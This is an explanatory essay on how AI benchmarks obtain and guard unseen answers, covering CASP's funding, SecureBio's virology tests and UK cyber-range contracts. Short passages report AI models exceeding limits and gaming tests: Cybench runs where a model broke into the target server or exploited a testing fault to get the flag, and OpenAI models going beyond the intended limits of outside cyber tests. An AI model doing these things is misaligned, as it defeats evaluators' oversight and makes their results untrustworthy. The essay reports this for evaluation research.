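An answer can be wrong even if no entrant influenced it. *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR in CASP14* compares the predictions with the raw NMR measurements as well as with the contributors' structures. For one target, T1029, the best model scored only 47 out of 100 against the contributor's structure. Yet the best models fitted the measurements better than that structure did, so the low score probably reflected a faulty answer. Checking models against raw data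 helps with both faulty and circular answers, but it takes far more work than applying a formula.

Lupas and Hartmann assessed the most accurate predictions in CASP14 and had also supplied one of the targets, Af1503, whose structure their department had failed to solve for years. Lupas told CASP's organisers that he could not "overstate my excitement" at the solution. He had some reason to be grateful to the entrant he was judging, although his message identifies it only by its code number, "group g427". Any gratitude couldn't affect the GDT_TS scores. It could have affected how warmly the assessors wrote about them, although these scores were high enough to justify almost any praise.

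### Google DeepMind's gift

For more than a decade, CASP's centre at the University of California, Davis, ran on a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The grant record, NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, lists $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year and an end date of May 31, 2025. *Science* and the health news outlet STAT reported that the grant lapsed, staff received termination notices, and Google DeepMind then made a one-time gift to keep CASP going for about twelve months.

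It isn't clear who has paid since. If the twelve months began before December 2025, they were over before the CASP17 conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. CASP's web pages for 2026 still carry the line "Sponsored by the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences", the NIH institute which made the old grant. The line may be left over from earlier rounds, so it is weak evidence that NIH has started paying again.

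Google DeepMind has a stake in CASP's results whether or not it enters. In CASP16, predicted structures from the public AlphaFold 3 server were slightly less accurate on single proteins than those of the best group, which also used AlphaFold. A company in that position would want its program to look good, but also to know where the program fails.

The gift gave Google DeepMind no obvious way to change a score. The contributors hold the answers, and the company doesn't pay them. All entrants receive the same sequences and must submit their predictions before the structures come out. The leading assessors for CASP17 work at institutions in five countries, and outsiders can recalculate the main scores. OpenAI paid for the questions in FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, whereas CASP gets its questions free from laboratories that wanted the structures anyway.

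A funder could have more influence over what CASP's organisers decide by judgement, such as the categories, the conference speakers and how much an entrant must reveal about its method. CASP has already made allowances for Google DeepMind on disclosure. Speakers are supposed to describe their methods in as much detail as a published paper would, but AlphaFold 2's team did not do so at the CASP14 conference. In the overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues explain that a company operates under different restraints and that CASP can't in practice insist on full code and data. Google DeepMind later published a detailed paper and released extensive code, but the delay caused controversy. The gift came years after CASP made this allowance, so it can't explain the decision. But if CASP did the same now, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether money had played a part.

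The plans for CASP17 don't seem to favour the donor, because the organisers prefer targets that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong. Mao and Yang report that a joint Chinese team took first place for single proteins and for protein complexes. The rankings are weaker evidence against favouritism than the choice of targets, because a funder would be more likely to influence what CASP tests than who wins.

The more serious danger is to CASP's survival. A single gift gives the donor little influence over a round already under way, but an organisation that needs money for the next round has a reason to keep the last donor happy. Readers can take this into account only if they know who paid. The CASP16 overview, published in November 2025, credits only the NIH grant, which is reasonable because the round took place in 2024. The CASP17 papers will need to name Google DeepMind if its money paid the staff who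 collected and scored the predictions.

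## How do biosecurity evaluators get sensitive questions?

Biosecurity evaluators usually can't borrow existing answers the way CASP does when laboratories lend it structures they measured for their own purposes. To test whether an AI model could help someone work with dangerous viruses, evaluators have to find people who know how that work goes wrong and pay them to write questions about it. They also have to decide how closely the questions may relate to making a weapon.

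The main example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio, a Boston non-profit that works on protection against biological threats, developed the VCT and has since built three more question sets that it doesn't publish.

### How virologists wrote the test

SecureBio wanted to find out whether a model could work out why an experiment had failed, as a good senior colleague can. People pick up much of this knowledge at the bench or in conversation and rarely write it down, so textbooks were little use as a source of questions.

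SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how it recruited its question writers. They needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, though the average was almost six years. Cold emails brought in many of them, but the project was hard to explain that way. Talking to dozens of virologists at the American Society for Virology's 43rd annual meeting also produced a lot of interest.

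68 experts contributed more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions using web search, and removed the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, fewer than two-thirds of those submitted. Of these, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

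The usual format gives between four and ten statements, and the model has to pick every correct one and no incorrect ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) writes the scoring rule as:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model picked. The term in brackets is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so there is no partial credit.

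Under this rule, a virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question right only 21% of the time (0.8 to the power of 7), assuming the judgements are independent. SecureBio's experts averaged 22.1%, even though each of them answered questions chosen to match their own specialities. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that they could also use the internet. A score of 22% is therefore compatible with knowing a good deal of virology, and it is well above the 1 in 128 chance of guessing a seven-statement question correctly.

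### What SecureBio offered the writers

SecureBio set out its terms in a notice for prospective contributors. The notice doesn't name the VCT, but it very probably describes that test or an early stage of it. In it, SecureBio criticises other tests for neglecting the visual side of laboratory work, and its own three unpublished question sets are text only, so the notice probably isn't for one of those. The contact address begins with "lab-mm", where "mm" probably stands for "multimodal", the usual word for tests that combine text and images. SecureBio also asks for the same one year of graduate-level research.

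SecureBio paid contributors for each completed question, and they could write as few as one. The notice doesn't state the rate. Anyone who recommended another specialist could earn $200 if the recruit submitted at least five questions good enough to stay in the final set. SecureBio invited contributors whose first batch was suitable to write as many more as they liked. It also offered to discuss another form of acknowledgement with scientists whose employers restrict paid outside work.

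Contributors could stay anonymous or have their names listed in the paper's acknowledgements. SecureBio would consider co-authorship only for people who did much more than write and review questions. CASP is more generous with authorship, but it has no other way to reward its contributors. Anonymity probably matters more in biosecurity, since some scientists may not want to appear on a public list of people who know how to handle dangerous viruses.

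SecureBio didn't allow contributors to draft questions with a language model because it was concerned that the questions might end up as training data. Anything typed into a commercial chatbot reaches the company that runs it. SecureBio has no obvious way to check whether contributors followed the rule, so it relies on their honesty.

SecureBio planned a peer-reviewed paper about its methods and findings, but reserved the right to publish the questions in full, in part or not at all, or to give access on conditions. The notice rules out open access to the test in one place, but in another it says the questions may be part of the publication. A virologist reading it couldn't have known how long a question would stay secret.

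The notice was also unclear about who would see the questions. SecureBio told contributors that the test was not meant for improving AI models and that the underlying data would "remain partitioned" from developers. Many contributors could have taken this to mean that AI companies would never get their questions. But Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, as quoted in TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, describes the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), a review of the year by two of SecureBio's leaders, reports that SecureBio now licenses its tests to several leading AI companies.

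SecureBio may have meant only that developers would not train on the data. The same notice mentions a commitment to make the results available to any organisation with a record of handling such datasets responsibly, so contributors had some warning that others might be involved. Still, they deserved to know whether SecureBio was promising to keep their questions out of training or away from the developer altogether.

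### How close the questions come to the hazard

The VCT covers virology methods that have both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, along with a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous. Every technique in the test is a standard one that researchers use daily for beneficial work.

This lets SecureBio test a worrying ability without writing down anything very dangerous. A model that can fix a failed experiment with an ordinary virus can probably do the same with a dangerous one, because many of the methods are the same. But SecureBio acknowledges that the test doesn't measure hazard directly.

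Some people object that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already be an expert. SecureBio partly agrees, but says manuals, tutorials and AI models can bring a novice to the point where the experiment fails and only experienced advice will help. The VCT's questions start at that point. SecureBio's claim is plausible, but a question-and-answer test can't confirm it because no novice takes part.

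The three unpublished tests cover different subjects. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) comes closest to dangerous work, covering laboratory work on a few groups of pathogens that experts chose for their potential for misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) tests knowledge that is rare rather than dangerous. It has 96 questions across 46 research scenarios, and SecureBio aimed them at the handful of specialists in the world who would know the answers. The model writes out its answers, and a marker checks each one against a list of things it must and must not contain.

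The test sizes and expert scores in the table come from SecureBio and Reflection AI. The model scores come from SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a model released in June 2026.

| Test | Questions | Format | Human experts | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | pick all correct statements, mostly with images | 22.1% on average | 52.0% | about 54% |
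| MBCT | 200 | pick all correct statements | median below 33% | 56.2% | about 60% |
| HPCT | 100 | pick all correct statements | median below 31% | 64.7% | – |
| WCB | 96 | written answer | average below 14% | 53.2% | 68% |

The GPT-5.5 figures are for a version that OpenAI supplied before release. SecureBio's later report implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59% on WCB, so differences of a few points shouldn't carry much weight. The experts usually answered only the questions in their own fields, while the models answered every question.

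SecureBio probably hides the MBCT, which covers routine laboratory knowledge, mainly to prevent contamination, whereas the HPCT is also an information hazard.

Models also often refuse to answer sensitive questions, which makes their performance hard to measure, a problem CASP doesn't have. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT and over half of the MBCT. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT. An evaluator that marks refusals as wrong will underestimate the model's knowledge, and one that ignores them will score each model on a different set of questions. Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but those may have been the easier ones.

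SecureBio asks developers for versions of their models without safety filters or safety training. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the GPT-5.5 assessment, and the model then refused only 0.1% of the HPCT questions. An evaluator with hazardous questions needs the developer's cooperation to get clear answers, which weakens the evaluator's position when they negotiate over who may see the questions.

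### SecureBio's terms for developers

In 2026 SecureBio published the rules it follows when it assesses a model. Developers may not train on any part of its tests. For private tests, which SecureBio holds and runs on a developer's behalf, it doesn't share solutions or other scoring information with the developer. It reports only overall scores, because a developer that knew which questions its model had failed could work on exactly those.

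SecureBio also places canary strings in its tests, which are unique pieces of text that let people search for copies of the tests or filter them out of training data. It regularly compares each model's scores on the shared questions with its scores on a holdout set.

That comparison can detect smaller leaks when there are more hidden questions. If SecureBio had 300 shared questions and 50 hidden ones, and a model scored around 50%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 15 percentage points. The leaks in Singh's experiment all raised scores by less than that, so a holdout set of this size could miss a leak with a similar effect. SecureBio could improve the check by testing whether other models show the same gap, which would suggest that the hidden questions are harder or easier than the shared ones.

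SecureBio redacts hazardous material and protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it uses a list of prompts that it thinks models should refuse, or consults people from universities, civil society and governments. Developers see its reports in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't have a result removed just because it makes their model look bad. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction affects its conclusions.

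In one example from the GPT-5.5 report, the model declined to recommend a tool for a sensitive task, then named several suitable tools anyway. SecureBio printed the reply with the task and the tools replaced by descriptions in square brackets, so readers can see that the refusal was incomplete without learning which tools the model named.

These terms protect a test best when SecureBio runs it. Reflection AI, which makes models that anyone can download, ran SecureBio's tests itself on its Beam model and 12 others. For WCB, it had the reference explanations and marking criteria, which it gave to a jury of three AI models. Mueller and Donoughe list WCB among SecureBio's non-public tests, so a developer can hold the answers to a test that is closed to the public.

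This probably doesn't break the rule about solutions, which applies to tests that SecureBio runs for developers. Reflection AI describes its copy of WCB as a "shared release". But a company that runs a test on its own computers sees its model's answer to every question, so SecureBio's practice of reporting only overall scores can't protect that copy. The main remaining safeguards are the ban on training, the canary strings and the hidden questions.

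Reflection AI's scores give no particular reason for suspicion. Beam came first on the HPCT, but only one percentage point separated the top five models. Beam tied for third on the text-only part of the VCT and came eighth on both MBCT and WCB.

Sharing also makes it harder to keep track of versions. Reflection AI used a July 2026 release of the VCT that has 279 questions instead of 322. It has 172 questions with images, down from 221, and 107 text-only questions, up from 101. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that the VCT results in OpenAI's report on o3 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro came from an early variant with slightly different questions. VCT scores are therefore fully comparable only if they come from the same release.

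Even with the same questions, models can rank differently when the testing software changes. With Anthropic's old software for running the VCT, Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56%. After an update, Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and a gap of three or four points between models from different companies is also weak evidence that one is better.

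### Commissioned tests

Developers also commission tests from specialist firms. Anthropic worked with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science on two long virology tasks, in which a model has to work through a complex process from beginning to end. These tasks can cover more sensitive material than a set of short questions can.

Some commissioned tests measure people as well as models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises a trial in which Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten members and up to two days to work. The participants came from Sepal AI and Mercor, which supply expert labour, and Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

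A developer that pays for such a test can examine dangerous abilities in detail without publishing anything hazardous, but outsiders then find the results hard to interpret. Ho and Berg, who write for the research group Epoch AI, give an example from that trial. The group without AI scored about 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score, or about 125%. Anthropic didn't explain whether a score above 100% was possible. Publishing the range of possible scores would hardly have helped a terrorist, so the danger of the material can't fully explain the lack of detail.

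One company's model also rarely takes another company's private test. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable as the Claude model in Anthropic's trial, but they note that outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in it.

The developer also decides when to stop using a test. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic dropped every chemical and biological test on which Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached the top of the useful range, as well as a set of "creative biology" questions from SecureBio. In its report on Mythos 5.1, it said it plans to drop another SecureBio test, about the screening of DNA orders, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. These decisions may well be sound, but if only the developer runs a test, nobody else can continue the series of scores to check.

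### Public proxies

A public proxy is a question about knowledge related to the hazard but safe enough to publish. The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. It was meant partly for research on "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model.

Anyone can run a public test, so it allows comparisons between companies that private trials don't. Ho and Berg found that the three publicly described tests that developers used most often to assess biological risk were the WMDP, the VCT and parts of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from the non-profit FutureHouse. But they thought many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz more than real laboratory work.

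LAB-Bench was closer to laboratory practice, but some of its questions were artificial. In one part, it inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. Questions like these are easy to produce because the correct answer already exists. However, someone with bad intentions could look up the correct protocol, so it isn't clear what finding the error proves.

By June 2025, models had come close to the maximum score on both the WMDP and the relevant parts of LAB-Bench. Improvement in the models and contamination of their training data could both have contributed, and the two are hard to separate when the questions are public. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than either benchmark, because its writers had tried to test practical knowledge that isn't on the internet. They also thought that poor scores on such tests are reassuring but good scores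 are ambiguous, because no set of questions captures all the difficulties of real laboratory work.

The VCT is also a kind of proxy, since it leaves out the most hazardous virology. It differs from the WMDP mainly in that more expert work went into it and fewer people can see it.

### Who can write harder questions?

By April 2026, two models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5, had outscored every expert who took the VCT. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already outscored the median expert, so the VCT's expert average was out of date as a warning threshold by the time SecureBio announced its results. Anthropic still treats any score above that average as notable.

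Later models have done a little better. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% and scored higher than every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2, 2026) found "mixed changes" and no distinct jump in biological ability in OpenAI's newest model. Models that anyone can download are not far behind. On the text-only part of the VCT, where experts averaged 21.1%, Beam scored 52% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%.

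A score below 60% suggests that many VCT questions are still too hard for current models, though some of the failures may be due to mistakes in the answer key. Each answer in the key represents the agreement of a few virologists, and SecureBio has noticed several questions on which models consistently give a different answer. Asking more experts may not settle which answers are correct, because the models outscore experts on the test.

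SecureBio attributes the models' lead to the scattered papers, patents and online discussions they have absorbed, which make them good at predicting what a group of experts would agree on. A single virologist knows only part of this material. If that is correct, a test based on expert agreement favours models, and finding better individual experts won't help for long.

WCB was an attempt to find rarer knowledge, but it has already become much easier for AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, while the average biologist with a doctorate scored less than 14%. Questions this specialised are also hard to check, because if only a handful of people know an answer, the evaluator has few reviewers to choose from, and they may guess who wrote the question. Language models could perhaps write harder questions, but the evaluator would then be giving secret material to the kind of system it is supposed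 to test.

Unpublished laboratory data is a more promising source. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied Anthropic with 1,000 unpublished variants of the protein shell of a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver genes. The model being tested has to predict which variants will assemble properly. In another task from Dyno, the model gets RNA sequences with scores from an experiment, but isn't told what the experiment measured. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score higher. Dyno has given this task to 57 people since 2018 and grades the models' work by the same rubric.

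As in CASP, the answers to the prediction tasks come from measurement, so they remain valid even if a model does better than every human. Because the virus is harmless and the RNA data are unlabelled, the questions can test skill at biological design while revealing very little that is dangerous. For the same reason, they provide only indirect evidence of dangerous ability. Mythos 5.1 did better than 90% of the human participants at predicting the RNA scores, and one of its eight attempts beat the best participant.

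Scientists can also draw questions from their own unpublished research. During the GPT-5.5 assessment, three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the model. In one exercise, they gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and asked what experiments to do. Its proposals largely matched a follow-up study that had been carried out but not published. The model also correctly interpreted two figures from that study. Such questions take almost no work to write because the research already exists. But scientists can't write hundreds of them this way, and each use sends unpublished results to a developer's system, which may keep them unless the developer has agreed not to.

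Evaluators can also have experts judge a model without fixed questions, though their ratings are noisy. Of three chemistry experts who rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it zero out of four.

The most direct test is to have people do harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help. It needs no secret answer key, because the experiment either works or fails. Ho and Berg think such trials could provide much stronger evidence than question sets. But the trials are expensive, and a task that is too simple or a laboratory that is too well equipped could exaggerate how much the model would help a real attacker. Ho and Berg suggest running the trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every new model.

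## How do cybersecurity evaluators get unseen challenges?

Cybersecurity evaluators reuse puzzles from hacking competitions, pay specialist firms to write private ones, or test models on real software. They can check answers more easily than SecureBio, which relied on several virologists agreeing, because they can run a model's attack and see whether it works. But secrecy is harder to keep. Competition players publish their solutions, software makers repair the flaws that tests depend on, and an evaluator who finds a new flaw has to warn the people who maintain the software.

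### Puzzles from hacking competitions

Most of these competitions use a format called capture the flag. The organiser hides a short piece of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or computer. Players who exploit the weakness can read the flag, which they submit as proof.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 such puzzles from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Hack The Box, a company that trains security staff, ran the competition behind 17 of them. Another 21 came from contests organised by two groups of capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and two from a government contest in Hong Kong. The organisers had already put the puzzles on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so Zhang and colleagues didn't need to commission any, but they didn't have exclusive use of the puzzles either.

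Competition puzzles come with a measure of difficulty, because hundreds of teams have already tried them. The fastest team took two minutes on the easiest puzzle in Cybench and almost 25 hours on the hardest. In 2024, none of the eight models in the study could, without hints, solve a puzzle that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The American AI safety institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and its British counterpart then used Cybench in a joint test of a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They allowed 100 steps instead of 15 and put different software around the model, which solved a puzzle that had taken people 75 minutes.

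The puzzles were never secret. Zhang and colleagues favoured competitions with detailed published solutions, which helped them check that each puzzle worked but also meant that the answers were unusually well documented online. They tried to limit contamination by choosing recent puzzles, nearly half of which came out after December 2023, when the training data of almost all the tested models ended. Choosing recent puzzles protects a test for only one generation of models, since developers can train the next one on newer data.

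An evaluator can replace the flag with new text, but a model that has seen a player's write-up can still use the same solution to find it. In Singh's experiment, models kept much of their advantage after the context around a leaked fact changed, which suggests that superficial changes to the challenge wouldn't help much more than replacing the flag.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned private puzzles before it adapted any public ones. Ghanem (2025), a researcher there, explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute thought it understood the risks it wanted to model better than competition organisers did. He considers public puzzles "effectively leaked" but still useful for comparing models with people.

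### Checking an answer by running it

Puzzle writers can prove that a capture-the-flag puzzle works by writing a program that solves it. Zhang and colleagues added a solution script to each Cybench task, and an automatic check ran the script and compared its output with the real flag. UK AISI recommends a similar check in Inspect Cyber, its free software for building tests. The version of Cybench in Inspect Evals, the institute's public library, lets anyone run the stored solutions to confirm that the puzzles are solvable.

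A new challenge therefore takes much less work to verify than a virology question, which other experts have to review. Writing the challenge may take as much work as writing the question.

A solution script shows that the intended route works, but a model may find an easier one that the author didn't notice. In early Cybench trials, the target server ran in the same environment as the model's tools, and the model got inside it with an ordinary administrator's command. In another case, the model found the flag in data left over from the set-up. Zhang and colleagues caught these shortcuts by inspecting the runs manually. They also describe an OpenAI test in which the challenge was broken, but the o1-preview model got the flag through a fault in the testing system. An automatic scorer would have counted each of these as a success, so evaluators still need experts to read what the model did.

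Flags also make it harder to keep answers from developers. SecureBio can run a private test without telling the developer which questions its model got right, but in a capture-the-flag challenge, the model obtains the flag when it succeeds. If the model runs on the developer's computers and the developer keeps a log, that log contains a complete solution and proof that it works. This makes the non-logging guarantees that UK AISI asks developers for more important here than in a question-and-answer test.

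### What the British government buys

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which publishes notices of its contracts and some of the contracts themselves. DSIT began in 2023 by hiring Trail of Bits, an American security firm that it said had a unique capability. It signed three larger contracts within about six weeks in the winter of 2024–25.

| Awarded | Supplier | Material | Value |
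|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Trail of Bits | structured tests of cyber abilities | £406,100 |
| December 2024 | Rethink Priorities | private capture-the-flag challenges | £545,000 |
| December 2024 | Hack The Box | simulated infrastructure networks | £590,500 |
| January 2025 | "SpecOpsInc" of Seattle | simulated company networks | £999,600 |

The notices and order forms don't give the number of challenges, so it isn't possible to work out a price per challenge or compare it with what SecureBio pays per question.

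DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), the order form for its contract with the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists a company called Crystal Peak as a key subcontractor. People at three organisations may therefore have seen the private challenges before any model was tested on them. The form leaves the questions of who owns the finished challenges and whether the supplier may sell similar ones elsewhere to the standard government terms and schedules that it incorporates.

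Buying this way is slow. Bidding closed in August 2024 and work started in December. The order form set June 3, 2025, as the end date, but a later notice from DSIT (2025) gives September 30. AI models improved a great deal in those 13 months. UK AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A challenge that no model could solve when DSIT asked for bids could have been solvable by the time it arrived.

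Private challenges also lack the free human results that competitions provide. UK AISI has had people attempt its own challenges to find out how hard they are, according to Ghanem. The institute also needs more than one set of challenges. It adjusts the prompts and tools around a model to get the best performance out of it, and it uses different tasks for this than for the final test so that it doesn't tune the model to the test.

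An earlier contract went to Gray Swan, an American AI security company. DSIT (2024) wanted "structured non-public capture-the-flag scenarios" for particular skills, a longer exercise simulating a whole attack, and a separate set of tests of models' safeguards. The department blacked out the start, expiry and delivery dates in the published version, *Short Form Contract for the Supply of Goods and/or Services*. It also marked the template's optional intellectual property clauses "Not applicable".

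The Gray Swan contract defines a conflict of interest as a conflict between the financial or personal duties of the supplier or its staff and their duties to DSIT. DSIT decides, in its reasonable opinion, whether one exists. A supplier that also worked for a developer might well fall under this definition, but outsiders could not tell whether DSIT had considered that conflict.

### Simulated networks

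UK AISI now mostly commissions cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers, instead of single puzzles. Ghanem gives several reasons. A typical puzzle involves a handful of Linux servers that can all reach each other, while a company's network has Windows machines, firewalls and many computers that don't help an attacker get further. An attacker has to explore the network, remember what they find in one place and use it in another. Much of this work is too boring for a competition, but models may get stuck on it. Puzzles also rarely include the monitoring software that real attackers try to avoid.

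The institute found few suitable ranges when it looked for them. Firms had built many of the existing ranges to train people, usually around one weakness at a time, and others suited the more limited AI systems of the early 2020s. Ghanem suspects good ranges are rare because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably a better use of their time.

DSIT's terms for its two range contracts are nearly identical. In its notice on the Hack The Box contract, DSIT (2025) asks for a realistic network, tasks within it, an automatic grader, and estimates of how much expertise a person would need. The supplier must provide a program that solves each task and give UK AISI all solutions. It must also keep the task details away from "any model with logging", meaning AI models whose operators keep records. DSIT (2025) set the same conditions in the other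 contract, for the company network.

The logging rule covers a leak that could happen when a supplier checks whether a new task is too easy. The quickest way to check is to try the task on a leading model, but this could send it to the developer that the government intends to test. SecureBio bans contributors from drafting questions with a language model for much the same reason.

Under DSIT's order form for Hack The Box (2024), the department pays after the preparation phase and after each completed scenario, so it doesn't have to pay for a network that doesn't work. Hack The Box also had to sign a letter about security. DSIT withheld three of the five special terms, two under the exemption for personal information and one under the exemption for commercial interests. The withheld terms could include an exclusivity agreement, but nothing in the public part of the form prevents Hack The Box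 from reusing what it learned.

The "SpecOpsInc" in the other notice is very probably SpecterOps, an American company that UK AISI thanks for designing and building its ranges. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, as well as custom ones, to governments and AI companies. The company bases them on attacks its staff have carried out for clients, and each has at least one known route to completion. A ready-made range suits an evaluator that needs one quickly, but the evaluator should ask who else has bought it, because a developer could have practised on the same network.

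Hack The Box also began selling a cyber range for testing AI agents in December 2025 (Ophie, 2025, *Hack The Box launches the world's first AI cyber range*). It promises new targets every week.

Other companies keep their tests private and sell access or results. In *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as partners. UK AISI also gave the company a contract worth nearly £500,000 to study attacks on AI systems and defences against them, according to PublicTechnology. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds multi-step attack scenarios, but Irregular keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination. It hasn't published prices or licence terms for them.

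Models can become good enough to solve a range even if it stays secret. UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Claude model also completed the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. If "The Last Ones" is the company network that DSIT ordered in January 2025, which seems likely, models were completing it little more than a year after delivery.

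A range can also look harder than it is if the evaluator stops the test too soon. OpenAI notes that raising the token limit on UK AISI's ranges from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the higher limit. An evaluator that tests with a low token limit might wrongly conclude that its material has years of use left.

One model can also spoil a range for the next. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using progress an earlier model had made on the same target. In an evaluation, this would be a kind of leak even if the questions had stayed secret, so the evaluator has to restore every machine to its original state between runs. RAND also thinks networks without active defenders may soon be too easy, so future ranges will probably need people or software defending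 them, which would make them more expensive.

Evaluators may also face stricter conditions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests at two outside evaluators, and said it would review its approach to such testing.

Some suppliers produce challenges in bulk to keep up. Turing's *The security evaluation environment frontier labs actually need*, a sales page, offers 50 cybersecurity tasks and promises 30 new ones a week. At that rate, Turing would take about 11 weeks to produce as many tasks as the VCT has questions. But it offers the tasks for training models as well as testing them, and it has tried them on four leading models to make sure they are difficult. The companies behind those models may already have the tasks in their logs, so even new tasks may not be unseen. DSIT's logging rule would forbid this kind of trial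 unless those companies kept no records.

### Flaws in real software

Evaluators can build challenges from real programs. They can use a flaw that the maintainers have already fixed, plant a new one, or ask a model to find one that nobody knows about.

Flaws that have already been fixed are the easiest to get. An evaluator installs an old version of a program and asks the model to break into it. The flaw is real, and the evaluator knows that an attack is possible. But maintainers usually publish the repair, and security researchers often explain the flaw in detail, so the model may remember the explanation. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that success on such a task can come from a mixture of reasoning, adapting a known attack and recall. The task still shows whether a model can turn a published flaw into a working attack, a dangerous ability in itself because many people are slow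 to update their software.

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. The organisers inserted new flaws into copies of widely used open-source programs. After the final in August 2025, DARPA announced that entrants had found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43.

Planting a flaw gives the evaluator a known answer that no one has published. It also endangers nobody, since only the contestants run the altered copies. But the original program is public, so a model that remembers the code well, or can download it, may be able to spot what the organisers changed. A flaw inserted to be found may also differ from the ones programmers make by accident.

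Irregular's FrontierCyber test, introduced in 2026, relies mainly on flaws that nobody has found yet. It uses real phones, routers, databases and other software in a laboratory. Irregular doesn't plant flaws in these systems or tell the model where to look. It gives every model the same starting point and the same objective, such as reading a phone's contacts through its web browser, and hides a flag where only a successful attacker could see it.

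Irregular doesn't know the solution either, so at first there is no answer key that could leak. This is a great advantage over a commissioned puzzle, whose author, subcontractor and buyer may all hold the answer. But Irregular can't be sure how difficult a challenge is, or even that a solution exists. If every model fails, the phone may have no flaw they could have reached from that starting point.

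Irregular deals with this by estimating the difficulty beforehand, from factors such as the programming language, the phone's defences and how thoroughly experts have examined the code. It sorts challenges into four grades and compares the estimates with the models' results across the whole set. It also looks for partial success. On one phone, for example, it installed an app with a distinctive name. A web browser has no legitimate way to see which apps are installed on a phone, so if a model working through the browser mentions that name, it has probably found a new flaw, even if it never reaches the flag.

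Real systems also change while a test is in use. A software update may close the only way in, or a researcher may publish a flaw that makes a hard challenge easy. Irregular therefore records the exact versions and settings it used, and compares models only if it tested them at the same time, even when the challenges are the same.

In its announcement, Irregular doesn't say what developers pay for FrontierCyber, what licence they get, or whether they see the working attacks their models produce. The last point is important because a developer could train its next model on those attacks.

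### When a test finds a new flaw

An undisclosed flaw is an excellent test question because no model can have been trained on a description of it, but it also endangers everyone who uses the software. Under the usual practice, called responsible disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to release a fix before publishing details. DARPA said it was disclosing to maintainers the 18 real flaws that its contestants found in addition to the planted ones. Irregular is also disclosing new findings to the affected companies, though it hasn't named them or given dates.

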